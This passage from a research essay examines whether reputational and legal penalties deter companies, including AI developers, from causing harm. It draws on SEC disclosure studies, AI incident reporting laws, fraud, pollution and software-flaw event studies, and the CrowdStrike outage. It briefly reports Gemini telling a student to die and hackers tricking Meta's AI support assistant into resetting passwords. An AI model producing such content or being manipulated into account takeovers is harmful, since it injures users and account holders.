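US public companies have to tell investors about important risks and events, so in principle an AI failure might appear in their filings. For each of the 307 incidents they had matched, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual and quarterly reports for the following 12 months, along with its 8-K forms, which companies use to announce major events between regular reports.

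Companies identified the specific incident in only 4 cases (1.3%). In another 3, they reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the incident that led to it. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about the same type of technology or harm, and 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm. For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing related.

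The few failures that companies reported tended to involve large costs or formal legal proceedings. The reported impact was about $304 million for one at the property company Zillow and about $478 million for one at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi business. Severe harm did not clearly make disclosure more likely. Companies reported 2 of the 42 severe incidents or their legal consequences, and 4 of the 215 mildest. With so few cases, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

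The search probably did not miss many disclosures. For 40 of the incidents where it had found no disclosure, the researchers read all the relevant filings in full and still found none. They did not search earnings calls, press releases or company blogs, where some of the incidents may well appear.

The 1.3% figure suggests that investors cannot count on filings to reveal failures that journalists have missed, because a company that leaves out a failure already in the newspapers is unlikely to volunteer one that nobody knows about. The figure is not the chance of getting caught, since the press had already reported these incidents. It also doesn't mean that companies broke the law. They have to disclose a risk only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would likely consider it important, and a chatbot's offensive answer rarely matters to Alphabet's value.

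The share of companies that mention AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). These warnings are often generic, and investors learn little from a warning that so many companies give.

Private companies do not have to file these reports, and Anthropic was private throughout the period that Chincholikar and Chawla studied. A stock market listing will require it to file, but the record of public companies gives little reason to expect that it will list its failures.

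### Who sees a mandatory report

Laws can make developers report failures that nobody else would find. When Wei and Heim did their survey in July 2025, only China and the European Union required such reports for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws of their own. But most reports under these laws go to officials, not customers.

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, since August 2025. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to report to national authorities. The second duty was due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for many systems. Chincholikar and Chawla, writing in October 2026, still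 describe their figures as a baseline from before mandatory reporting under the Act. Neither duty requires the authorities to publish each report.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. It covers losing control of a model if someone is injured, for example, but not a chatbot leaking bank details. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, which begins to address the failures that outsiders cannot see.

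The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of them, with the information anonymized and combined. That summary might make people trust the whole industry less, but it would give no customer a reason to leave one developer for another.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. It takes effect in January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described calls for a national AI incident database like those for aircraft and medical devices.

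Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable. A company that expects a fine or a scandal has a reason to report as little as possible, so confidential reporting may prevent more accidents than public reporting would, though not through fear of reputational damage. Confidential reports can still lead to a reputational penalty if officials investigate and then name the company. The British financial regulators in the study by Armour and colleagues worked this way, and the companies' shares fell when the notices came out.

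US rules on cyberattacks are a model for making developers disclose incidents directly to the public. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cyber incident on a public 8-K form within four business days of deciding that it is material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a similar 8-K item for AI incidents, which might include systematic model failures and major service outages. They would also reverse 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting, so that the requirement would cover unlisted labs too.

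This proposal would strengthen reputational deterrence the most, because customers and investors would learn the developer's name within days. But the developer would decide whether an incident was material, meaning important to investors. A developer whose model helped a stranger steal $25 million might lose no sales, and could then conclude that it didn't have to announce the incident.

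## Why harm to customers is punished more than harm to outsiders

People and firms that do business with a company leave or demand better terms mostly to protect themselves, so their reaction to bad news depends on whether it changes how they expect the company to treat them. A developer whose model helps a criminal rob a stranger may lose no sales, even if the story is widely reported, because it gives customers little reason to fear for themselves.

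*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The chemicals harm fishermen downstream, who have never bought anything from the company and so cannot punish it by buying less. The company's customers could buy less, but they have little reason to, because the plating is as good as before. If the company had sold them thinner plating than it promised, they would have had good reason to go elsewhere.

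### Fraud and pollution

In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott published a study of 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. The companies' shares lost an average of $60.8 million in value, according to the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught. Fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of the fall, and Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Armour and colleagues note in their review of this research that the large losses followed misconduct against customers, suppliers or investors, while reputational losses from misconduct affecting the public or other third parties were small and statistically insignificant.

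Karpoff explained Enron's collapse the same way. The company's corrected accounts still showed that it made $880 million in 2000, and he thought it had a profitable core even if half of that was bogus. But firms that traded electricity no longer trusted Enron to honor its deals, so the sound part of the business failed too.

In their later study of accounting fraud, Karpoff and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the fall in companies' value to lost trust. They found that this reputational penalty was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten promises such as supporting a product for years after selling it. That fits the mechanism well, since a buyer who depends on an unwritten promise has a lot to lose if the seller lies.

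Share prices show only that investors expected counterparties to react. *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime* (Alexander, 1999) has more direct evidence from federal crimes by public companies. When criminal allegations arose, there were often reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings with the company.

Pollution mostly harms people who don't trade with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000 in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and 1.58% when it reported formal charges, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Those falls are about as large as the average in the British study of financial regulators, but in the pollution cases the legal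 costs were large enough to account for them.

Data on legal penalties were available for 148 of the events. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average compliance or cleanup cost was $93.6 million. These penalties averaged 2.26% of the polluter's market value, while the average share loss was only 0.62%, so there was no remaining loss to attribute to lost trust. Some cases were first reported in the press when the company settled, and investors may already have expected the penalties by then. When those cases were excluded, legal penalties left about 20.5% of the share loss unexplained, but this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

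Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more share value. The type of harm made no clear difference, although it should have if public outrage were driving the losses.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study and confirmed its findings. In more recent data, they found smaller share-price falls and again no significant reputational penalty on average. The average legal penalty had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to companies' market values. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent. But the newer results partly address Mirova's objection that the original data end before social media and sustainable investing could have made polluters' reputations matter more.

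Neither study rules out a modest penalty, or a large one for a few notorious polluters. But the original sample came from a single newspaper, so it probably contained unusually newsworthy cases, which should have made a reputational penalty easier to find.

Karpoff has argued from the fraud results that the market keeps businesses honest better than new regulation would. But his pollution results suggest that this works only when the victims can stop dealing with the company.

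### Two kinds of victim under the same regulators

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victims, including the laws and industries involved. Armour and colleagues could make a closer comparison because all 40 of their cases came from British financial enforcement, and 29 involved financial companies. In 26 cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling products or disclosing news to shareholders late. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties. Some of these companies had weak checks against money laundering, and others had traded to move a market price or failed to report trades in other companies' shares.

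| | Customers or investors | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine, as a share of market value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation, as a share of market value | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The 0.43% gain is not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found a wrong against customers. The difference between the two groups' share-price reactions is significant, and the general pattern held when they put back the cases they had excluded because of leaks or confusing news. The type of victim still mattered after they allowed for company size, the payments the company made, the date and whether it was a financial firm.

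Their headline result is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines across all 40 cases. The ratio falls to about five when compensation is added to the fines. In the 26 customer and investor cases, reputational losses were about seven and a half times fines and compensation combined.

Regulators apparently did not consider the third-party wrongs less serious, since they imposed larger fines on those companies relative to their value. Still, 14 cases is a small sample, and few people outside finance would be upset about an unreported trade. The result is therefore weak evidence of how customers would react if a company's product killed a stranger.

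If the British averages applied to the earlier example of a company with later profits worth $1 billion and a 20% yearly chance of exposure, the company would spend up to $5.2 million a year to avoid wronging customers, but only about $380,000 to avoid wronging outsiders. A regulator that wanted equal care for both groups would have to multiply the fine for wronging outsiders by about 14. In a column about their study, Armour and colleagues likewise conclude that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties. This gap could matter far more for AI than in these cases, since most victims of a catastrophe would never have dealt with the developer.

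### What companies tell investors about AI harms

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether harm to other people eventually becomes a financial risk for AI companies by looking for signs of it in the companies' SEC filings.

The SEC requires companies to disclose only the risks that are material to investors, a standard known as financial materiality. It leaves out harm to other people unless that harm threatens the company's finances. Its defenders think that's enough, because serious harm eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. A different standard, impact materiality, has companies disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if these never cost the company anything. European sustainability reporting combines the two.

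If the defenders of financial materiality are right, companies should sooner or later mention most of the kinds of harm that their AI systems cause. The researchers checked this in three steps:

1. **Label the incidents.** They gathered 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 out of three public databases. An AI model assigned each one to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, fraud or security vulnerabilities, and identified the companies that had provided or deployed the system.
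2. **Label the filings.** They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. The model applied the same 24 labels to passages about AI in the sections where companies list their risks.
3. **Compare the two.** For each incident, they checked whether the company had named that type of risk in its filings beforehand, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

A human coder labeled samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, and the labels closely matched the model's in both samples. The third step could be completed for 1,901 incidents. Most of the others involved no company that files with the SEC, and some companies had no suitable filing before or after the incident.

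In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors in its filings about "harmful content" from AI. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not name that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

This test required only one general sentence about the right type of risk. It was much more lenient than the one by Chincholikar and Chawla, who looked for the incident itself in company filings and found it 1.3% of the time. Even so, in half of the 1,901 incidents, no company involved had named the risk type before or after the incident.

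In their filings, companies named the risk type in 67% of system failures, meaning cases where a system malfunctioned, gave wrong information or came under attack. They named it in only 2% of social system harms, a category that includes concentration of power and damage to the information environment or democratic processes. By type of victim, they named it in 59% of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 47% of those that harmed groups, and 22% of those that harmed society.

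The gap also appears within individual companies. Microsoft had named the risk type in advance for 60% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 66% and 0% for Alphabet, and 61% and 4% for Meta.

The size of the gap depends on how finely the risks are divided. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. Allmendinger and colleagues consider the broad categories too generous, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about damage to the whole information environment. That is a fair point, but the 98% figure still partly reflects their choice of categories.

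They acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that they observed disclosures and not costs. A harm missing from the filings may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. They think the first explanation is more likely, because companies disclose discrimination and privacy risks more often, and people harmed in those ways can complain, sue or leave.

Companies can also warn about risks that never cost them money. Many added general AI warnings in a wave after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers counted 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% of these came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. So a warning in a filing is only a rough guide to where a company expects to lose money. Even during this wave, no more than 2% of companies mentioned any of the social system harms.

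The study also does not divide victims neatly into customers and outsiders. If a car with driver assistance hits a pedestrian, that can count as a system failure even though the pedestrian never dealt with the carmaker. Tesla had warned in advance about the relevant type of risk in 93% of its incidents, and its filings described accidents causing death or injury. A pedestrian may have no business to withdraw from Tesla but can sue. The results therefore fit a broader rule that companies tell investors about a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. Customers do this by leaving and outsiders mostly by suing, but only the loss of customers is a reputational penalty.

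Harm to counterparties doesn't always show up in filings either. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to the hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. Amazon had named the type of risk in advance for only eight of 150 incidents. The researchers think this is probably because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size.

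### How the rule works for AI products

Suppose a chatbot tells a paying subscriber that she can claim a tax deduction that does not exist, and she has to pay a penalty. Other subscribers ask it similar questions, so they learn from her story that it could mislead them too. Now suppose a criminal uses an image tool from the same developer to fake an identity document and defraud a stranger. The tool did what its user wanted. The stranger has no subscription to cancel, and the story may even make the tool more appealing to other subscribers, because it shows how realistic the images are.

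Two kinds of incident at Meta show a similar contrast. In April 2026, hackers tricked the company's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts, including the retailer Sephora's. Everyone with an Instagram account had reason to worry. Meta had already warned investors about attacks on its AI systems. In its next quarterly report, less than two weeks after the hacking began, it added that AI agents exposed their users to risk, without saying that any incident had occurred.

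The second kind is scam advertising on Facebook that uses deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of real people. The scammer is the paying customer, and the victim often has no way to make Meta pay, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. For 42% of fraud, scam and manipulation incidents across all companies, the filings did not mention that type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues had expected companies to disclose it more often, and they attribute the gap to the losses rarely reaching the company.

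When companies had not warned about a risk before an incident, they added a warning afterwards in 9% of cases across all types of risk, and in 25% of cases for fraud. The researchers think companies do this once they come under pressure, but they cannot tell from their data what kind of pressure it was.

Customers can sometimes learn a lot about their own safety from harm to an outsider. If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian because its software failed to detect her, passengers learn that the same software might fail to detect a truck, which gives them a reason to stop using the service.

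A company that lies to outsiders may also lose the trust of its customers. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine mention an argument that customers who learn that a company falsified environmental documents may start to doubt the safety or quality of its products. Their sample includes the chemical company FMC, which US authorities indicted in 1980 for giving false data about the carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river. Similarly, if an AI developer lied to a government about whether its model could help someone make a weapon, a bank using the model might wonder whether the developer had also lied about its security tests.

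The best predictor of a reputational penalty is probably what counterparties learn from the news about their own prospects, and the victim's identity is a rough guide to that. But customers may not draw many conclusions from harm to other people. Customers of a company that dumped chemicals in a river could have inferred that it was careless with its products too. If they did, the effect on share prices was too small for the pollution studies to detect.

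### When outsiders' anger reaches a company

Many people care about harm to strangers, and some of them are a company's customers, suppliers or employees. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine describe several ways these people could punish a polluter. Customers can boycott it, and employees and suppliers can demand better terms. A waste company with a bad record may also find it harder to get a site for its next incinerator. AI developers could have similar trouble finding sites for data centers.

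The share losses measured in the pollution studies already include the cost of boycotts and local opposition, to the extent that investors foresaw it. If that cost had usually been large, the losses would have clearly exceeded the legal penalties, and on average they didn't. This is a good reason to doubt that outrage alone will usually cost a company much.

However, the studies include only companies that broke the rules. Surveys cited by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine suggest that managers comply with environmental rules partly because they care about their company's image. Companies that obeyed the rules because they feared public anger would not be in the sample, so the studies could underestimate how much that fear deters violations. The studies also cannot show how many such companies there were.

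The results may also apply poorly to AI staff. A skilled researcher with offers from two rival labs can leave easily and is hard to replace, which was probably less true of most workers at a chemical plant. Both staff and users have turned against AI labs over how the labs treated other people. A business customer that has built its software around one developer's model is less able to leave, because the money, time and disruption involved in moving to a rival may outweigh its disapproval.

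Outsiders' anger is therefore most likely to hurt a company when it spreads to people who can withhold something the company needs without losing much themselves. Anger also has more effect when people can picture a victim. The family of someone killed by a car can speak to reporters and hire a lawyer. When an algorithm slightly worsens the news that millions of people read, nobody in particular has a claim, and it is hard to organize a campaign around any one person's loss.

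Voters and regulators can penalize a company even if its customers don't care. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6%, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for practices it bans. These legal penalties deter only where a law covers the harm and somebody enforces it. The government institutes that test AI models for safety can publish bad results but cannot fine the developer.

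Legal penalties can also be hard to predict. In 283 pollution cases from 1980 to 1991, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine found an average fine or damage award of $9.43 million but a median of only $600,000. Penalty size had no robust relationship with company size or type of violation, so a manager deciding how much to spend on protecting outsiders would have had little idea what a violation would cost.

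## What software vendors lose when flaws are found

Business software vendors' measured losses are small when flaws are found. The fraud and pollution studies suggest the harm to their reputations should be large, because the flaws mostly hurt their own customers. Software is the closest precedent for AI models because buyers of both expect flaws, bear most of the resulting losses under their contracts, and find it expensive to switch to a rival.

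### Why angry customers stay

A switching cost is the money, time and disruption a customer faces when moving to a rival. Suppose a hospital expects its records software to cause $300,000 more damage a year than a rival's product would. Switching would save it $1.5 million over five years. If moving the records and retraining the staff costs $2 million, the hospital stays even if it is angry with the vendor.

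A customer who leaves a widely used product also gives up the advantages of its popularity. New staff already know how to use it, other programs connect to it, and business partners send files in its formats.

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, give a simple formula for what a security flaw costs a vendor:

vendor's cost = cost of the patch + λ × users' losses

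A vendor pays for the patch, the update that fixes the flaw, and also bears a share of users' losses, λ, through lost sales, lost trust or legal liability. If the patch costs $2 million and users lose $500 million, the vendor's total cost is $7 million when λ is 1% and $102 million when it is 20%. Telang and Wattal expect λ to depend on the kind of flaw, on competition and on how willing users are to punish the vendor. High switching costs and standard software licenses, which limit the vendor's liability, keep λ low.

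Customers also struggle to tell which vendors are careless. ITPro's *A robust cyber security industry requires software vendors to pull their weight* points out that buyers can't easily judge what is well built if all software constantly needs updates. Popular products attract more hackers and researchers, so a long list of known flaws may only mean that a product has many users. Customers often share the blame. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, which tracked server software at more than 150,000 US organizations from 2000 to 2018, found that 57% used versions with severe flaws even when secure versions were available.

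### The share-price loss

In 2007, Telang and Wattal published one of the first papers to measure what vendors lose when flaws in their software are announced. They collected 146 announcements of security flaws from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, which coordinates responses to security problems. The announcements covered 18 listed vendors over about five years. On the day of an announcement, the vendor's shares fell by an average of 0.63% relative to normal returns, a loss of $0.86 billion in market value.

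Judging by the two figures together, the typical vendor seems to have been worth well over $100 billion, so the dollar amount mostly reflects very large companies such as Microsoft. A vendor worth $1 billion would lose about $6 million at the same rate.

The loss was about 0.8 percentage points larger when the vendor had no patch ready. Flaws that could expose confidential information led to losses about 0.75 points larger than other flaws did, and severe flaws led to larger losses than mild ones. But investors did not punish a vendor more when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor found it itself.

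These losses include the cost of writing the patch, so the reputational penalty is somewhat smaller. On the other hand, investors already expect any large program to have flaws, so the share price reacts only to flaws that are worse or more numerous than they expected.

### Whether to announce a flaw

The result about outsiders matters when a vendor is deciding whether to announce a flaw that nobody else knows about. Suppose that announcing it with a patch costs 0.4% of the vendor's value, and that it would cost 1.2% if an outsider published it before a patch was ready. The 0.4% is invented, but the 0.8-point gap between the two figures comes from Telang and Wattal. If the vendor keeps quiet, its expected loss is 1.2% multiplied by the chance that an outsider publishes the flaw, so keeping quiet costs less if that chance is below one in three.

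Many outsiders warn the vendor privately and give it time to write a patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, may publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. If the vendor can meet such a deadline, it loses only 0.4% when an outsider finds the flaw, the same as if it had announced the flaw itself. It can therefore expect to lose less by staying silent whenever discovery is less than certain. The deadline encourages the vendor to write patches quickly but gives it little reason to announce flaws that only it has found.

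This assumes that investors treat the two kinds of discovery alike. With 146 announcements, Telang and Wattal could have missed a moderate difference. They also compared losses by who found the flaw, which doesn't show how much a vendor would lose if customers caught it hiding a flaw it knew about. That loss could be much larger.

### What later studies found

Flaws that reach the newspapers are probably worse than average. Anwar, Khormali and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, avoided this bias by using the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of publicly known flaws. They gathered 101,580 flaws disclosed up to May 2018 and matched them to 202 listed vendors. They then used a neural network to predict each vendor's share price from earlier prices, and compared the prediction with the actual price over three days.

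They found that 155 of the 202 vendors suffered a loss on at least one of the three days. This is weak evidence, because they counted a loss of any size. If flaws had no effect and each day's result were a coin flip, about 177 vendors would have a loss on at least one day. The days are not independent, so the number expected by chance is lower, but chance could easily produce 155. The severity of a flaw was also only weakly correlated with the share-price reaction (0.11 to 0.12).

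Ottonello and Rizzo (2024), in *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, used a more conventional event study. They linked flaws made public between 2006 and 2023 to 66 vendors and their listed customers. Over three days, a vendor's shares fell by 0.22% to 0.27% relative to those of other software companies. That is less than half the fall Telang and Wattal found, although the two studies used different kinds of flaws and different event windows.

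Customers did worse than the vendors. Their shares barely moved in the first three days, apparently because investors did not work out who used the faulty product, but fell 0.6% to 0.8% over the next quarter. The customers also suffered more cyberattacks, and their investment and sales growth declined. When hackers attacked a customer through such a flaw, its shares fell by 1.1% to 1.3% in three days, at least four times the vendor's percentage loss.

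These averages give a rough idea of λ. A vendor worth $100 billion that loses 0.25% of its value loses $250 million. If it has 58 listed customers, the average in the study, and each is worth $10 billion and loses 0.7%, the customers lose $4.1 billion in total. The vendor's loss is about 6% of that. The company values are invented, and the vendor's loss includes the cost of the patch.

Ottonello and Rizzo also found that customers were more likely to hire a cybersecurity firm for the first time after a flaw. They did not study whether customers left the vendor, but customers who find leaving too expensive would probably buy extra protection instead.

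Flaws did more damage when the vendor had a larger market share. But Anwar and colleagues noticed that large vendors' share prices seemed to fall less, perhaps because a flaw in one product matters little to a company that sells hundreds. If both patterns are real, the vendors whose flaws do the most harm have the weakest financial reason to prevent them.

Companies lose more when hackers break into their own systems. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 attacks that US companies reported to investors as material, and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% over seven days. Technology companies did no worse than others. Returns varied widely, and the companies themselves considered these attacks serious, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the average for software flaws.

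### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside Windows to stop attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a faulty update without first trying it on a small group of their machines. About 8.5 million computers crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion.

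CrowdStrike's shares fell by about a quarter over the first two trading days (Struta and Sabater, 2024). In late August they were still down about 20%, or $20 billion, according to Claims Journal's *CrowdStrike Earnings to Shed Light on Fallout From Global Windows Outage* (2024). Shares in its rivals SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had risen by 25.4% and 8.3%, apparently because investors expected CrowdStrike's customers to switch to them.

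Security officials at several companies were unhappy with CrowdStrike but disclosed no plans to leave, according to Gulf Business' *CrowdStrike chaos could prompt rethink among customers*, and analysts doubted that rivals would gain much. One analyst said a hack would have been more worrying than a bad technical update, which fits Telang and Wattal's finding that flaws exposing confidential information cost vendors more.

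Almost a year after the outage, CrowdStrike (2025) reported a gross retention rate of 97%, down from about 98% before the outage. This rate is the share of subscription revenue that remains after customers cancel or cut back, so the company was losing only about an extra 1% of its subscription revenue a year.

The outage hurt CrowdStrike's new sales more than its existing business. In the quarter to October 2024, the first full quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike added about $153 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions), compared with $223 million in the same quarter of 2023. The $153 million is calculated from the following year's figure of $265 million, which was a 73% increase. New customers can choose a rival without paying to switch, and existing customers can put off buying more.

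| Quarter ending | Annual recurring revenue added | Total at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about $153 million | about $4.0 billion |
| April 2025 | $194 million | $4.4 billion |
| July 2025 | $221 million | $4.66 billion |
| October 2025 | $265 million | $4.92 billion |
| July 2026 | $333 million | $5.84 billion |
| October 2026 | $419 million | $6.26 billion |

In August 2025, CrowdStrike announced that growth had picked up a quarter sooner than it expected. A year later, it reported that its retention rates had risen. In November 2026, it agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, for $43.9 billion in shares, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. put CrowdStrike's value at about $235 billion, more than twice what it had been before the outage.

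The recovery suggests that investors in July 2024 expected far more customers to leave than did. The outage may still have cost CrowdStrike money in the long run. Demand for security software grew strongly over the same period, and the company might have grown even faster without the outage.

CrowdStrike compensated many customers with extra products and subscription time instead of cash. In August 2024 it expected these packages to reduce its subscription revenue by about $60 million over the next two quarters, roughly 1% of Parametrix's estimate of the harm. The packages also introduced customers to Flex, a subscription in which they commit to spending a total amount and choose among CrowdStrike's products. According to Statementdog's summary of a December 2025 earnings call, the compensation program increased the use of Flex. A customer who uses more of a vendor's products has more to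 replace if it leaves, so the compensation probably made it harder for customers to leave CrowdStrike.

Lawsuits have been slower. Delta Air Lines, which said the outage had cost it more than $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, to which such caps often do not apply. The US government also investigated Delta over its slow recovery and closed the inquiry in 2026, as reported in iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

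United Airlines' insurer argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline for its losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If CrowdStrike was among them, it has paid more than the public record shows. But the insurer is making this argument to avoid paying United's claim, and the money may have come from other companies.

The outage came amid renewed interest in a federal law that would make software developers liable for harm from flawed code (Musser, 2025). In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) use CrowdStrike as a test case and prefer a mostly voluntary system for holding vendors accountable, with some regulation. Both approaches would raise λ without relying on customers to leave.

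### Microsoft and customers with few alternatives

CrowdStrike had direct competitors, and customers could replace Falcon while keeping the rest of their software. Microsoft's customers had a harder choice in 2023, after hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email it hosted for 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, reported on the intrusion in April 2024. Its criticism of Microsoft was unusually harsh for an official report on a company's security. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul." It also criticized the company for taking months to correct a public statement about how the hackers had probably obtained the key.

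Microsoft's revenue still grew by 16% in the year to June 2024 and by 15% the year after. Demand for cloud computing and AI drove much of that growth, so some lost sales may not be visible in the totals. But there was no sign that customers left in large numbers. A government department that wanted to leave would have had to replace its email, document software, login system and often its operating system, all of which worked together.

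Customers who can't leave can still complain, and large ones can get results. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed activity logs, for which Microsoft charged extra. After the attack, under pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra cost. Small customers rarely have such influence. Official scrutiny can also disappear. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the review board.

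### What carries over to AI models

AI developers share several of the software industry's protections. Users expect chatbots to make mistakes, and developers' terms of service limit their liability. A developer can often blame the company that deployed its model, much as software vendors blame customers who don't install patches.

Switching AI developers can be much easier than replacing CrowdStrike's Falcon. A customer replacing Falcon has to install new software on every machine. Many AI developers accept requests in the same format, so a company whose own program sends requests to a model can sometimes switch by editing one setting. If a scandal worries such a company, it can leave the same day.

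Other AI customers are less free to switch. A bank that has spent six months tuning its instructions to one model, testing the answers and getting approval from its security team would have to repeat much of that work to use another. An office worker whose employer provides an assistant inside its document software may have no choice. Switching also helps only if a rival's model is safer, and customers can't easily find that out.

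Repairs also differ, because a software patch usually removes a flaw for good once customers install it. An AI developer can train a model to refuse a harmful request, but a user may get the same answer by rewording the request. Telang and Wattal found larger losses for unpatched flaws, which suggests that investors could react more strongly to a model flaw that nobody knows how to fix. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can update it for everyone at once, so no customer stays exposed for years by failing to install a patch. A bad update also reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

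Easy switching does not necessarily make a developer more careful, because it also increases competition, which leaves less profit to lose. The company in the earlier example, with a yearly profit of $100 million and 5% of it at stake, would spend up to $10 million a year on caution. If easier switching raised the share at stake to 20% but cut the company's profit to $25 million, the limit would still be $10 million.

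## What data breaches and privacy scandals cost companies

In a data breach, outsiders obtain personal information held by a company. Customers have good reason to react because a criminal may now have their card number, and shoppers can change stores far more easily than a hospital can replace its records software. Some breached companies' share prices fall, but the average loss is small and hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Most customers return to their old habits within weeks or months.

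### How investors react

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) published the first event study of security breaches, using 43 reported in newspapers. They found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall, but a clear fall in the 11 cases where intruders had reached confidential data. Attacks that only defaced a website or knocked it offline had no significant effect.

*Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) examined 79 cases in which personal information was exposed in any way, including through stolen laptops, lost backup tapes and careless handling by staff. On average, the companies' shares fell by 0.41% relative to normal returns on the day of the news and by 0.58% over two days. Over three days the loss was 0.46% and no longer statistically significant. After ten days the shares were slightly up, though estimates over longer windows are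 less reliable.

ChoicePoint, a data broker, let criminals obtain more than 163,000 people's credit reports. Its shares fell 18% within a few weeks, from $46.01 to $37.64, but had recovered a year later. The people in those reports had never chosen to deal with ChoicePoint, so they had no business to take elsewhere.

Retailers' shares fell by 1.57% on the day a breach was reported, while those of financial companies barely moved. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that shoppers can change stores more easily than they can change banks, which fits the argument about switching costs. But the difference is based on only 14 retail cases, and it was no longer significant once they controlled for other features of the breaches.

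These studies measured the whole fall in value, which includes a breach's direct costs as well as any reputational penalty. Tanimura and Wehrly (2015), in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, tried to separate the two in 152 cases from 2000 to 2007. They estimated what each breach would cost in notification letters, lawyers, staff time and fines, and compared this with the average share-price fall of 0.23%. For lost customer data, the direct costs were large enough to explain the fall, leaving no reputational penalty.

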